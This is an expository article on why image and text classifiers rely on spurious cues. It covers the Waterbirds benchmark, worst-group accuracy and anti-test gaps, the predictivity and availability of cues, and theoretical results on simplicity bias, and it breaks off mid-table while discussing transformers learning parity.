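# Why classifiers that resist obvious shortcuts still fail on subtle spurious correlations

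## Spurious cues and how reliance on them is tested

A machine learning classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or product reviews, into categories. It learns to do this from training data, a set of examples already labeled with the right answer. Spurious correlations are patterns in the data that go with the label but have nothing to do with the task. A classifier that relies on one does well while the pattern holds and badly when it no longer does. Other names for the problem include shortcut learning, dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand human language but was responding to its questioners' faces.

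The standard example of a spurious cue is the background in pictures of birds. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, trained an ordinary image network to separate waterbirds from landbirds. On new pictures with land backgrounds, the network recognized 99.7% of the landbirds but only 57.3% of the waterbirds, and it labeled the remaining waterbirds as landbirds.

The bird in such a picture is the core feature, the part of the input that determines the correct label. The background is a spurious cue, which correlates with the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task. A spurious cue becomes a shortcut when a trained model relies on it. Kumar's network learned by empirical risk minimization (ERM), which is ordinary training, in which an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to minimize its average error on the training examples. That average does not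 distinguish errors about birds from errors about scenery.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) created the data set behind these figures, Waterbirds, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They took an existing collection of bird photographs and labelled seabirds and waterfowl as waterbirds and every other species as landbirds. They then cut out each bird and pasted it onto a new background of either water (ocean or lakes) or land (forest). In the training set, they put 95% of the birds in each class on the matching background and 5% on the other. In the test set, they split each class evenly between the two backgrounds to have enough examples of the rare combinations to measure.

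Each combination of label and cue forms a group. The group sizes below come from *ExMap* (2024), a paper on a method for finding such groups, and appear beside the accuracy of Kumar's network.

| Group | Training images | Test images | Accuracy (Kumar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | 99.7% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 | 77.8% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 | 57.3% |
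| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 | 93.6% |

The background alone gives the correct label for 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95%. This share is called the cue's predictivity. A rule based on the background would mislabel just 240 images, only 56 of which show a waterbird.

### A correlation in the data, a shortcut in the model

The 95% figure describes the data and doesn't show whether a given model uses the background. In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) build their definitions on this distinction. A spurious correlation is a property of the data set, and a shortcut occurs only when a model bases its decisions on that correlation.

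An ordinary test cannot show whether a classifier relies on the intended feature or a spurious cue. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network could tell them apart by at least three rules, based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules also worked on new images with the same layout, so the network's high score on them could not show which rule it had learned. When the researchers moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to the level of guessing, which showed that it had learned position.

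Reliance on a cue is a matter of degree, and a network that relies on the background can still have learned to recognize the bird. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, gave a network ordinary training on their own version of Waterbirds, and its accuracy on its weakest group was 73.8%. When they replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey, the same network reached 93.7% without further training. Greying out the background is a counterfactual edit, a change that removes or adds one cue and leaves the correct label as it was. Even a network whose training set contained no mismatched birds improved from 38.4% to 94%. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's output score for a whole picture is roughly the score for the bird plus the score for the background, which explains how a strong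 background can override a bird that the network would otherwise classify correctly.

### When a correlation counts as spurious

Steinmann and colleagues argue that even a perfect correlation can be spurious, and they seem right. In the version of Waterbirds without mismatched birds, the background predicts every training label but has no bearing on what kind of bird is in the picture. By contrast, *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) comes close to requiring that a spurious cue be weak or accidental, since its formal definition calls the spurious attribute "non-predictive" of the label.

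The background is irrelevant only because the task is to classify the bird. Steinmann and colleagues point out that if the task were to name the habitat, the background would be the core feature and the bird would be the spurious cue for the same images. A correlation can become a shortcut whether it exists in the world or only in the dataset. Waterbirds do spend more time on water than landbirds do, while a photographer's signature might appear in every waterbird picture only because of how someone collected the data.

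Whether a correlation is spurious also depends on where the model will be used. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) calls a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. Suppose that 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on green pasture, and 90% in another. The link between cows and green is strong in both countries, but its strength differs, and it may disappear in photographs taken on a sandy beach.

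They make the point precisely with a small linear model. Let X₁ be a cause of Y and X₂ an effect of Y:

Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

where X₁ itself also has variance σ². The best linear prediction of Y from both variables gives X₂ the weight σ²/(σ² + 1). That comes to 0.91 in a setting where σ² is 10 and to 0.95 where it is 20. A prediction from X₁ alone has weight 1 in both. So ordinary training leans heavily on X₂, and with good reason, because X₂ really is the better predictor in both settings. But if something later disturbs X₂ without touching Y, the error has no upper limit.

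The same sort of cue is legitimate where its link to the label is stable. Naturalists and their software both use location to identify species. iNaturalist's *What does "Expected Nearby" mean?* explains that the wildlife-recording service by default suggests only species that both resemble the photograph and are likely to occur at the spot, if there are any. *Multi-Scale ViT Inference with Habitat-Fit Priors and kNN Retrieval* (2026) describes a plant-identification system that lowers the probability of species with few or no training records within 250 km, and of those that usually grow at a different altitude. According to *Generating Binary Species Range Maps* (2024), several groups have found that combining an image classifier with an estimate of each species' range can raise accuracy.

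Discarding context can also reduce accuracy. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) trained models on only the backgrounds of everyday photographs in nine categories. These models reached roughly 40 to 50% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. Training on images with randomly swapped backgrounds made a model much more robust to misleading backgrounds but less accurate on unaltered photographs. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) proposes a method that keeps the unstable cues and adjusts how it uses them in each new setting.

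Whether a correlation is spurious depends on what the task is and where the model will be used, and researchers often leave this vague. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) reviews 287 papers on the subject. Only 12 used a causal definition, the standard one in statistics. In 126, the largest group, a correlation counted as spurious if it failed to generalize to new data, and in 104 if it was irrelevant to the task. Others applied the term to cues that a human would not use or that cause harm when used. Bell and Wang add that researchers who appeal to generalization rarely specify which new data they mean. This is a serious omission, since no correlation holds under every conceivable change of data.

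### Worst-group accuracy and the anti-test gap

There are two standard ways to test whether a classifier relies on a suspected cue. The first is to measure worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy on any single group. The following table illustrates this with invented results for 2,000 test images, split evenly between the two classes. As in training, 95% of the birds appear on the matching background.

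| Group (invented figures) | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 950 | 912 | 96% |
| Waterbird on land | 50 | 18 | 36% |
| Landbird on water | 50 | 31 | 62% |
| Landbird on land | 950 | 931 | 98% |
| All | 2,000 | 1,892 | 94.6% |

The model's average accuracy is 94.6%, but its worst-group accuracy is 36%. The failure has little effect on the average because the two mismatched groups make up only a twentieth of the images. A rule based only on the background would have a higher average accuracy, 95%, and a worst-group accuracy of zero.

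Real models come close to these numbers. *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Contrastive Models through Visual Representations* (2024) reports 90.41% accuracy on average and 35.67% on the worst group of Waterbirds for a version of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, without any training on the data set. Sagawa and colleagues got 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group with ordinary training. When they added a strong penalty on large parameters, the average fell to 95.7% and the worst group to 21.3%. When they instead stopped after a single pass through the data, the figures were 93.8% and 6.7%, so the average was only 3.5 points lower than with ordinary training while the worst group was 53.3 points lower.

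Average accuracies from different papers are comparable only if they were calculated the same way. Sagawa and colleagues report 97.3%, weighting the four groups by their shares of the training set because their test set is deliberately balanced. Kumar reports 85.8%, which is the plain average over the test images. Weighted by training shares, Kumar's four group accuracies average 97.0%, so the two networks are about equally good.

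The second method compares a model's scores on two test sets. One keeps the training link between cue and label, and the other, the anti-test set, reverses it. The gap is the first score minus the second, and it should be near zero for a model that ignores the cue. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, used this method with Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops. They added the word "honestly" to none of the one-star reviews, a quarter of the two-star reviews, and so on up to all of the five-star reviews. In the anti-test set, they reversed these proportions. After training on the altered reviews, the language model BERT predicted the star rating correctly 63.4% of the time on the normal test set and 36.4% on the anti-test set, a gap of 27 points.

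For the invented birds the gap follows from the table. If the accuracy within each group stays the same, an anti-test set with 95% of the birds on the wrong background gives 51.4%, and the gap is 43.2 points. More generally, with two classes of equal size, let p be the share of matching images in the normal test, A the mean accuracy on the two matched groups and M the mean accuracy on the two mismatched ones. Then:

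gap = (2p − 1) × (A − M)

With p = 0.95, A = 97% and M = 49%, the gap is 0.9 × 48, or 43.2 points. The same model tested with p = 0.6 would have a gap of only 9.6 points. A gap can therefore be small because the model barely uses the cue or because the test barely changes it, so gaps from different benchmarks are not directly comparable. The gap also averages over groups, so it can be small even when accuracy on one group is very low.

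Both measures have close variants. Xiao and colleagues compare accuracy on objects pasted onto backgrounds from their own class with accuracy on objects pasted onto random backgrounds, which breaks the link between object and background without reversing it. They found differences of 6 to 14 points for models trained on ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) applies the group method to AI agents that choose between tools, and measures the loss on the worst group minus the average loss. In that study, a formatting tag that had accompanied factual questions in training could make an agent run a web search on a mathematics problem that called for code.

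Neither test measures a model's reliance on a cue directly, and low scores can have other causes. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) warns that weak classifiers often err because they have not learned the task or confuse similar classes, rather than because they use a shortcut. Kirichenko and colleagues trained one network on Waterbirds images with the backgrounds replaced by plain grey, so it could not learn a link between background and label from them. On normal Waterbirds images, its worst-group accuracy was still only 75.2%, hardly better than the 73.8% of the network trained with the backgrounds. Unfamiliar backgrounds may have interfered with its predictions, or it may have retained some tendency from its earlier training on ImageNet. Either way, worst-group accuracy alone does not establish that a model learned the planted shortcut, which is one reason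 to question how valid a benchmark Waterbirds is.

### What a single planted cue leaves open

A model can pass both tests and still rely on a spurious cue, because both require someone to name the cue beforehand in order to build the groups and the reversed test set. If the photographer's signature appeared on 95% of the waterbird pictures and 5% of the landbird pictures, whatever the background, a model that used only the signature and ignored the bird would be 95% accurate in all four groups. It would pass both tests, with a worst-group accuracy of 95% and a background gap of zero.

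Even in less extreme cases, accurate models differ in the cues they use. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* examined two classifiers that did well on a task involving eyeglasses, and found that they relied on different features, including distinct spurious ones. The cues that researchers plant tend to be easy to spot. Zhou and colleagues criticize earlier work on text for mostly attaching particular letters, punctuation marks or words to the beginning or end of a passage. To avoid this, they constructed seven kinds of cue, including some based on style or subject.

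Passing a test built on one planted cue logically implies nothing about a model's reliance on other cues, as the signature shows. It could still be good evidence in practice, if whatever keeps a network from using a conspicuous cue also keeps it from using less conspicuous ones.

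## What makes a cue obvious or subtle

A network that ignores obvious cues may still rely on subtle ones, depending on what makes a cue obvious and to whom. Researchers use "subtle" in at least five senses, and a cue that is subtle in one sense may be obvious in the others.

### Five meanings of "subtle"

In the most literal sense, a cue is subtle when people cannot see it. Saving a photograph as a JPEG leaves traces in the pixels that people rarely notice. Yet in *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) found that a simple classifier could predict the compression settings from the internal features of standard image networks with accuracy well above chance.

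People can look straight at a pattern and fail to use it, so *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) is too optimistic about visible cues when it says that inspection easily finds them, while invisible ones require formal tools. In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) asked people to sort made-up figures of coloured patches into five categories. In one experiment, the figures had no consistent shape and a single other feature determined the category. People sorted 98.7% of new figures correctly when that feature was the colour of the whole figure, but only 17.5%, no better than guessing, when it was the position and colour of one patch. A convolutional neural network (CNN), a common type of image network, learned both features. New participants still did no better than chance with the single patch after the researchers told them what to look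 for, showed them each figure for three seconds instead of one, and offered a larger bonus.

A cue can also be subtle because it is weakly tied to the label. Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, trained a network to tell men from women in photographs where 10% of the men and none of the women wore eyeglasses. The glasses are easy to see, but if men and women are equally common, the rule "glasses mean a man, no glasses mean a woman" is right only 55% of the time. Even so, the network was much less accurate on women with glasses than one trained on photographs without glasses. Although glasses were a weak predictor overall, everyone who wore them in the training set was a man. Even rarer cues can have an effect. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) found that networks could learn a spurious pattern from one to three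 examples.

Other cues, such as parity, are hard for the network to extract. Suppose half the positions in a string of bits matter and the rest are noise, and the label depends on whether the positions that matter contain an odd or even number of ones. Changing any one of those bits changes the label, so someone who knows all but one of them can only guess. Parity can therefore give the correct label every time and still be very hard to learn. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, found that a simple network with 8,000 training examples reliably learned the rule for strings of up to 16 bits.

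Writing style is subtle in another way, because it is spread over the whole text. Zhou and colleagues rewrite an entire short beer review instead of inserting a word such as "honestly". The formal version praises a "remarkable equilibrium on the palate", and the Shakespearean one opens with "Hark!" Readers notice the style at once, but a tester cannot remove it by deleting one word. Single words can still carry some of the style, as "thine" would suggest Shakespeare on its own. On the Yelp reviews, the author's style produced as large a gap for BERT as "honestly" did.

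Finally, a cue may be subtle only because nobody thought to test for it. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a paper on detecting shortcuts in medical images, cites models that used chest drains as a proxy for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. These drains are tubes inserted to treat the condition, and they are easy to see on an X-ray. In another case, the identity of the scanner predicted hip fractures perfectly. Some cues would be hard for anyone to list. Dartmouth Health reports that, in a study led by its researchers, models could predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans.

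Explanation methods, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a prediction, do not solve this problem. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) tested them on models that relied on a planted tag, stripe or blur. The tag and stripe were plainly visible, but the methods did not reveal a model's reliance on them to a tester who did not know about the cue and had only images without it. The methods also struggled to reveal reliance on the blur, which people could not see.

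### Predictivity and availability

The two properties that most directly affect what a network learns are how strongly a cue is tied to the label and how easily the network can extract it. Researchers have often combined them. Mulchandani and Kim, for example, follow earlier work in treating a feature as easier to learn if it appears in more training images, covers more area, is near the centre and varies little. These criteria mix how common a feature is across the data set with its size and position within an image.

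Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate the two under the names predictivity and availability. They built artificial data sets in which they could set each one independently. Every example has a label y, either +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers, or latent features: z_s for the spurious cue and z_c for the core feature. Both tend to have the same sign as the label:

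z_s = y·μ_s + noise

z_c = y·μ_c + noise

Each noise term follows a normal distribution with variance 1, and the two terms have a correlation of 0.6 in the main experiments. The sign of either number gives a guess at the label. Its predictivity, ρ, is the probability that this guess is right:

ρ = Pr(sign(z) = y) = Φ(μ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so a larger μ means a more reliable cue. A predictivity of 0.9 requires a μ of 1.28, and a predictivity of 0.85 requires 1.04.

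The network never receives z_s and z_c themselves. Its input x is a list of 100 numbers that mixes the two:

x = α_s·w_s·z_s + α_c·w_c·z_c

Each w is a random vector of length 1. Each α is an amplification factor, the first of two settings that control availability. Raising α_s makes the spurious cue larger in the input without making it more predictive of the label. In a real image, this might correspond to a cue that covers more pixels or appears several times.

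The other setting, nesting (η), determines how deeply the data-generating process buries a cue. Before adding the two parts together, the researchers can pass either one through η layers of a random nonlinear network. At η = 0 the cue enters the input unchanged, and as η increases, the classifier has to undo more layers of scrambling to recover it.

### Why shortcut bias is measured against an optimum

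Using a spurious cue reduces errors as long as its correlation with the label holds, as in the linear model of Arjovsky and colleagues. If both cues in the setup above have a predictivity of 0.9, the best possible classifier weights them equally and is right 92.4% of the time, compared with 90% for either cue alone. If the predictivity of z_s drops to 0.85, the best classifier still gives it about 40% as much weight as z_c.

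Hermann and colleagues therefore define shortcut bias as the excess over this justified use:

shortcut bias = reliance of the model − reliance of the optimal classifier

They find the optimal classifier with linear discriminant analysis, a standard statistical method that suits data of this form. To measure reliance, they give the model 900 test inputs that evenly cover the combinations of z_s and z_c, and compare its decisions with the sign of each number:

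reliance = (2/n) × ( |Σ ŷ·sign(z_s)| − |Σ ŷ·sign(z_c)| )

Here n is the number of test inputs and ŷ is the model's decision, coded as 0 or 1. A model that uses only the spurious cue scores +1, one that uses only the core feature scores −1, and one that uses both equally scores 0.

A model with a positive shortcut bias uses the cue more than the optimal classifier does, but it may still rely more on the core feature. When z_s has a predictivity of 0.85 and z_c of 0.9, the optimal classifier's reliance is about −0.67. A network with a shortcut bias of 0.53, as in one example from Hermann and colleagues, would then have a reliance of about −0.14 and still lean slightly towards the core feature.

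A classifier with a shortcut bias of zero can also fail in new conditions. For example, the optimal classifier for two cues with a predictivity of 0.9 weights them equally and reaches 92.4% accuracy. If an anti-test set reverses the link between z_s and the label, the cues cancel out and accuracy falls to 50%, while a classifier that used only z_c would stay at 90%. So shortcut bias is the right measure for studying why networks over-use some cues, but anyone deciding whether to trust a network in new conditions needs the gap or the worst-group accuracy.

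### When availability outweighs predictivity

In their main experiment, Hermann and colleagues fixed the core feature's predictivity at 0.9 and trained eight-layer networks on 3,200 examples. The networks relied more on the spurious cue than on the core feature when the two were equally predictive but the cue was more amplified. With enough amplification, they could do so even when the cue was less predictive. The pattern also appeared when the researchers changed the correlation between the noise terms to 0.4 or 0.8.

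Shortcut bias also depended on the network's design. It grew with the number of layers when the spurious cue was amplified 64 times as much as the core feature, with a predictivity of 0.85. Most networks apply a nonlinear function between layers, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Purely linear networks showed relatively little bias, but a single hidden layer with a nonlinear function was enough to produce a bias.

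A mathematical analysis of very wide networks with one hidden layer points the same way. In a linear network, neither cue gains an advantage from being more available. A ReLU network, by contrast, is more sensitive to the spurious cue whenever

α_s·μ_s > α_c·μ_c

Amplification can therefore make up for lower predictivity. By this formula, a cue with a predictivity of 0.85 needs only about 1.2 times the amplification of a core feature with a predictivity of 0.9. The derivation approximates the ReLU network and assumes that examples in the same class differ little, so the exact threshold may not apply to real networks.

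Nesting had a similar effect to amplification. When both cues had the same amplification but the core feature was more deeply nested, the networks favoured the spurious cue. Paren found a more extreme version of this effect with networks given five easy cues that were each right 60% of the time and one parity cue that was always right. With 8,000 training examples, the networks fitted about 99.9% of the training data, but most struggled to use the parity cue once it was ten bits long.

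Hermann and colleagues then tested images that contained a circle, whose colour was the spurious cue, and a square, whose colour was the core feature. They trained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, and varied the size of the circle. When the two shapes were equally predictive, the network's shortcut bias grew with the circle's size. When the circle covered four times as many pixels as the square, the network was biased towards the circle even if the square was more predictive.

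The same mechanism helps explain the failures on Waterbirds. The researchers built training sets in which the bird gave the correct label 99% of the time and varied how well the background predicted the label. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on mismatched images fell much more than it would for an optimal classifier. The researchers also made the background less available by enlarging the bird, removing patches of scenery or turning the scenery grey. Each change improved accuracy on mismatched images. Blurring the background or adding noise to it also made networks rely more on the bird.

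Predictivity still matters. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) used photographs overlaid with artificial textures. Weakening the link between texture and label reduced reliance on the texture more than degrading the images did when the link was left intact.

The effect of depth may not be general either. Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023), in *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, varied the size of the network and the difficulty of the task. Larger networks relied less on the spurious cue when the core feature was complex but could always give the correct label, and more when the classes overlapped, so that no rule based on the core feature could be perfect. Hermann and colleagues' artificial data resemble the overlapping case, since their core feature is right only 90% of the time.

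### Availability depends on the network

Predictivity is easy to calculate, but availability has no agreed measure. Paren lists several candidates, including how many parameters a network needs to learn the cue and how well a linear classifier can detect it before training. Hermann and colleagues infer from networks' over-use of the Waterbirds background that it is more available than the bird, so using that availability to explain the over-use would be circular. They provide better evidence by altering the background and then observing the effect.

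Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, propose a measure of availability for real data sets. It uses the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of which patterns a network learns fastest. A labelling of the images is highly available if it closely matches those patterns. On Waterbirds and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, shortcut labels were less accurate than the true labels but more available. The researchers chose these shortcut labels by inspecting a trained network's predictions, which makes the result less independent than it looks. In a test that avoided this problem, they used images of digits with a patch in the corner and found that the patch became more available as it grew from 1 to 49 pixels.

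Lim and colleagues also found that linear networks favour a spurious cue when most training examples share it. This result is largely compatible with the finding that such networks are nearly unbiased. Lim and colleagues analysed the best linear fit to lopsided training data. That fit uses the cue because it helps predict the training labels, and the shortcut bias measure subtracts this kind of use.

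The same cue can be available to one network but not another. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) describes images of digits with a white patch in the bottom left corner for even numbers and the bottom right for odd ones. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network that is sensitive to position, learned to use the patch and did badly when the patch's position became random. The patch did not harm Deep Sets, a model that processes each piece of the image separately and then combines the results.

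Paren compared MLPs with transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. The transformers handled unreliable cues better but were worse at extracting complex ones. With 80,000 examples and 10,000 training steps, the MLP reliably learned parity for strings of up to 22 bits, while the transformer did no better than chance on 18-bit strings. With ten times as many steps, the transformer learned the 18-bit rule perfectly, so availability also depends on the length of training. The two networks also differed in size and training settings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture.

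How obvious a cue is also depends on the model's earlier training. Lovering and colleagues found that they could predict how much a feature would influence a language model from how easy it was to extract after initial training and how much evidence for it the later training data contained. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) builds on this finding.

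People and networks differ in which cues they pick up easily. In other experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, a figure's shape indicated its category in 80% of the training examples, while a second feature, such as the colour of one segment, always did. Human participants relied on shape and ignored the colour, whereas the CNN relied on the colour. The cues that seem obvious to a tester are therefore a poor guide to which ones a network will use.

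### Five cues compared

The ratings below are approximate. Compression counts as weakly tied to the label because Stojnić and colleagues measured an association of only 0.047, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the standard version of ImageNet. The last column assumes a tester who checks only for single words and image backgrounds. The word "honestly" would get a "no" in every column.

| Cue | Hard for people to see | Weakly tied to the label | Hard for the network to extract | Spread over the whole input | Not thought of by the tester |
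|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Eyeglasses on 10% of men | No | Yes | No | No | Possibly |
| Parity of a long string of bits | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shakespearean style | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chest drain | No | No | No | No | Yes |

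## How networks come to learn weak and complex cues

The usual explanation for shortcuts is simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple patterns before complex ones. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) summarizes two findings behind this view. Both concern stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic training method, which reduces a network's error in small steps, using a few examples at a time. Kalimeris and colleagues (2019) found that networks trained this way at first make much the same predictions as the best linear model and learn more complex patterns later. Shah and colleagues (2020) trained networks on artificial data with one simple and one complex feature. The networks relied heavily on the simple one, even when it predicted the label slightly less well.

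The findings on simplicity bias concern easy patterns that compete with hard ones, so they don't show what happens when a subtle cue, such as writing style, is as complex as the task itself. Simplicity bias seems to imply that such a cue is harmless, because the network would have no reason to learn it first and the core feature predicts the label better.

### A data set with adjustable complexity

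In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) built a data set to study how networks learn weak and complex cues. Each input is a string of core bits, cue bits and noise bits, all written as +1 or −1. A core function turns the core bits into the label, which is also +1 or −1, and a cue function turns the cue bits into a second such value. To create an example, the researchers decide at random whether the two values should agree, with probability λ that they do, and then draw a string that fits. λ is therefore the cue's predictivity, and at λ = 0.5 the cue carries no information about the label.

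One type of function they used is parity, which for bits written this way is simply their product. The number of bits it uses is its degree. Suppose the core function is the parity of bits 1 to 3, the cue function is the parity of bits 4 and 5, and bit 6 is noise. Take this string:

+1, −1, −1, +1, −1, +1

core = (+1) × (−1) × (−1) = +1

cue = (+1) × (−1) = −1

This example is mismatched because its label is +1 but its cue is −1. Changing bit 5 to +1 would be a counterfactual edit, because it would change the cue to +1 without changing the label. Of the 64 possible strings, 32 are matched and 32 are mismatched, and at λ = 0.9 each matched string appears nine times as often as each mismatched one. The cue depends only on the combination of bits 4 and 5, so a tester who checked one position at a time would never find it.

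The other type is the staircase function, which gives +1 if the following sum is zero or more, and −1 otherwise:

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + …

For the bits −1, +1, −1, the staircase function's sum is −1 − 1 + 1 = −1, so the result is −1. With three bits, the first bit alone gives the right answer for six of the eight possible strings. A network can start with that bit and improve by taking in more, whereas knowing only some of the bits in a parity doesn't help predict the result. The time needed to learn a parity grows exponentially with its degree, while the time for a staircase function grows much more slowly. Qiu and colleagues consider staircase functions more like real tasks, which also tend to be learned gradually.

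### Complex cues still delay the core feature

The main experiments used two-layer networks with 100 neurons. The researchers trained them with SGD on a constant supply of new examples and recorded how long they took to reach 97.5% accuracy on data where cue and label were unrelated. Simple cues and highly predictive cues delayed learning of the core feature most, but even a cue nearly as complex as the core feature caused a substantial delay.

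Predictivity had little effect on the delay up to about 0.8, but above that the delay rose steeply. Even at 0.99, networks trained on unlimited examples eventually learned the core feature perfectly. With a fixed set of 20,000 parity examples, many runs never learned it well.

Two calculations help explain these results. At the start of training, the learning signal for the cue bits of a parity, relative to the signal for the core bits, is roughly

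(2λ − 1) × n^((c − s)/2)

where n is the length of the string, c the degree of the core function and s the degree of the cue function. The formula leaves out a constant that depends on the two degrees. If the cue is simpler than the core feature, its advantage grows quickly with the difference in degree. If the degrees are equal, the ratio is just 2λ − 1, or 0.8 for a predictivity of 0.9. An equally complex cue thus starts with four fifths of the core feature's learning signal, which is far from nothing.

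The other calculation concerns what happens after part of the network has learned the cue. That part predicts the label with confidence λ, so the remaining error is 1 − λ on each matched example and λ on each mismatched one. Weighted by how common the two kinds are, the average error is

λ(1 − λ) + (1 − λ)λ = 2λ(1 − λ)

compared with ½ for a network that has learned nothing. Errors drive learning, so the signal for the core feature falls to 4λ(1 − λ) of what it would have been without the cue.

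| Predictivity of the cue | Learning signal left for the core feature |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 96% |
| 0.8 | 64% |
| 0.9 | 36% |
| 0.95 | 19% |
| 0.99 | 4% |

This fits the steep rise in delay above 0.8. It also explains why simple cues do the most harm, since a network that learns the cue sooner spends longer with a reduced signal. The calculation assumes that the network has finished learning the cue but hasn't started on the core feature. That describes the parity experiments fairly well, but on staircase functions the networks learned both at once, which is a problem for training methods that rely on the network learning the cue first.

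Qiu and colleagues also tested real images, joining each photograph of a truck or car to a second picture that matched the label 95% of the time. From easiest to hardest, the second picture showed a handwritten 0 or 1, a handwritten 7 or 9, or a dress or coat. As with the staircase functions, harder cues did less damage to the final result. Networks pretrained on ImageNet were much less sensitive to all three cues. The evidence that a cue almost as complex as the true feature does real harm therefore comes mainly from small networks trained on artificial data.

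### The cue remains after the core feature is learned

In the Boolean experiments, separate neurons learned the cue and the core feature. Some neurons gave large weights to the cue bits early in training, and nearly all of them kept those weights. Others gave the cue bits little weight early on and gradually came to respond to the core bits. The researchers saw the same division in a four-layer network.

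Their evidence for such a division in image networks is weaker. They retrained the last layer of a Waterbirds network twice, once to predict the bird and once to predict the background. The bird predictor relied on 135 neurons and the background predictor on 72, with six in common. But random sets of 135 and 72 neurons, drawn from the network's 1,622 active neurons, would also share about six.

Retraining only the last layer also tests whether a network still encodes a cue, because it leaves the internal features unchanged. The Boolean networks kept encoding a highly predictive cue long after they had learned the core feature, even when the researchers penalized large weights. This happens because some reliance on the cue still slightly reduces the training error until the network becomes infinitely confident in the core feature. A cue with a predictivity of about 0.6, however, faded over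 time.

Lim and colleagues argue that a widely shared cue has a lasting influence in linear networks because the examples within each group vary. If the examples in each group were almost identical, group sizes would no longer affect the result. The class boundary behaved the same way in a small test with a two-layer ReLU network.

A network can encode a cue without using it as a shortcut. If it has learned the core feature well, it can be right whatever the cue indicates. But the cue might still change the decision when the core feature is hard to make out, for example if the bird is small or half hidden.

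### A proof for a very simple cue

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves how severe the delay can become. In its setting, the label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of two bits, a parity of degree two. The cue is a third bit, and the remaining bits are noise. Let d be the total number of bits and q the share of mismatched examples, so the cue's predictivity is 1 − q.

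The theorem applies when q shrinks faster than 1/log d as the strings get longer. A two-layer ReLU network then gets almost every matched example right and almost every mismatched one wrong, even after enough training steps to learn XOR if there were no cue. The proof follows the network's weights through training:

1. Within a very short time, each neuron's weight on the cue bit has the sign that makes it useful for predicting the label.
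2. The weights on the cue then grow exponentially. The weights on the core bits can grow at a similar rate, but their initial push is smaller by a factor of about √d, so they fall far behind.
3. The cue soon decides nearly every prediction. The network is now confidently right on the matched examples, which therefore contribute almost nothing to further learning. The mismatched examples are too rare to make up for this, and the core feature hardly grows.

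The theorem covers only a limited amount of training, so it does not rule out the network learning XOR later. It also requires mismatched examples to become vanishingly rare. When the researchers kept q fixed in simulations with 100 bits and ten neurons, some neurons learned XOR if q was large enough. The weights on the cue shrank from their peak but did not disappear, and the neurons again divided between the cue and the core feature.

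A simplified calculation for one neuron gives the speed at which the core feature grows once the cue is established:

R = 2q(1 − q) × log((1 − q)/q)

This value is 0.40 when 10% of examples are mismatched, 0.09 at 1% and 0.014 at 0.1%. Rare mismatches therefore slow the learning of the core feature but don't prevent it, which is consistent with the finding that networks eventually learned it at a predictivity of 0.99.

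The proof covers only two-layer networks, strings of bits, and one cue competing with one core feature. The cue is simpler than the core feature, so the theorem supports the standard account of simplicity bias but does not show what happens when the two are similarly complex.

### When a stronger cue helps

Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, found a case in which a more predictive cue made networks more likely to learn the right rule. They trained small transformers on lists of five whole numbers from 0 to 19. The label was whether the sum was odd or even, and the cue was whether the largest number was odd or even. A run succeeded if, at any regular check during training, it got all 2,048 examples right in an anti-test set where the cue was always wrong. The table gives the share of 30 runs that succeeded. A head is the part of a transformer layer that selects which numbers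 to use.

| Transformer | Cue right 50% of the time | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
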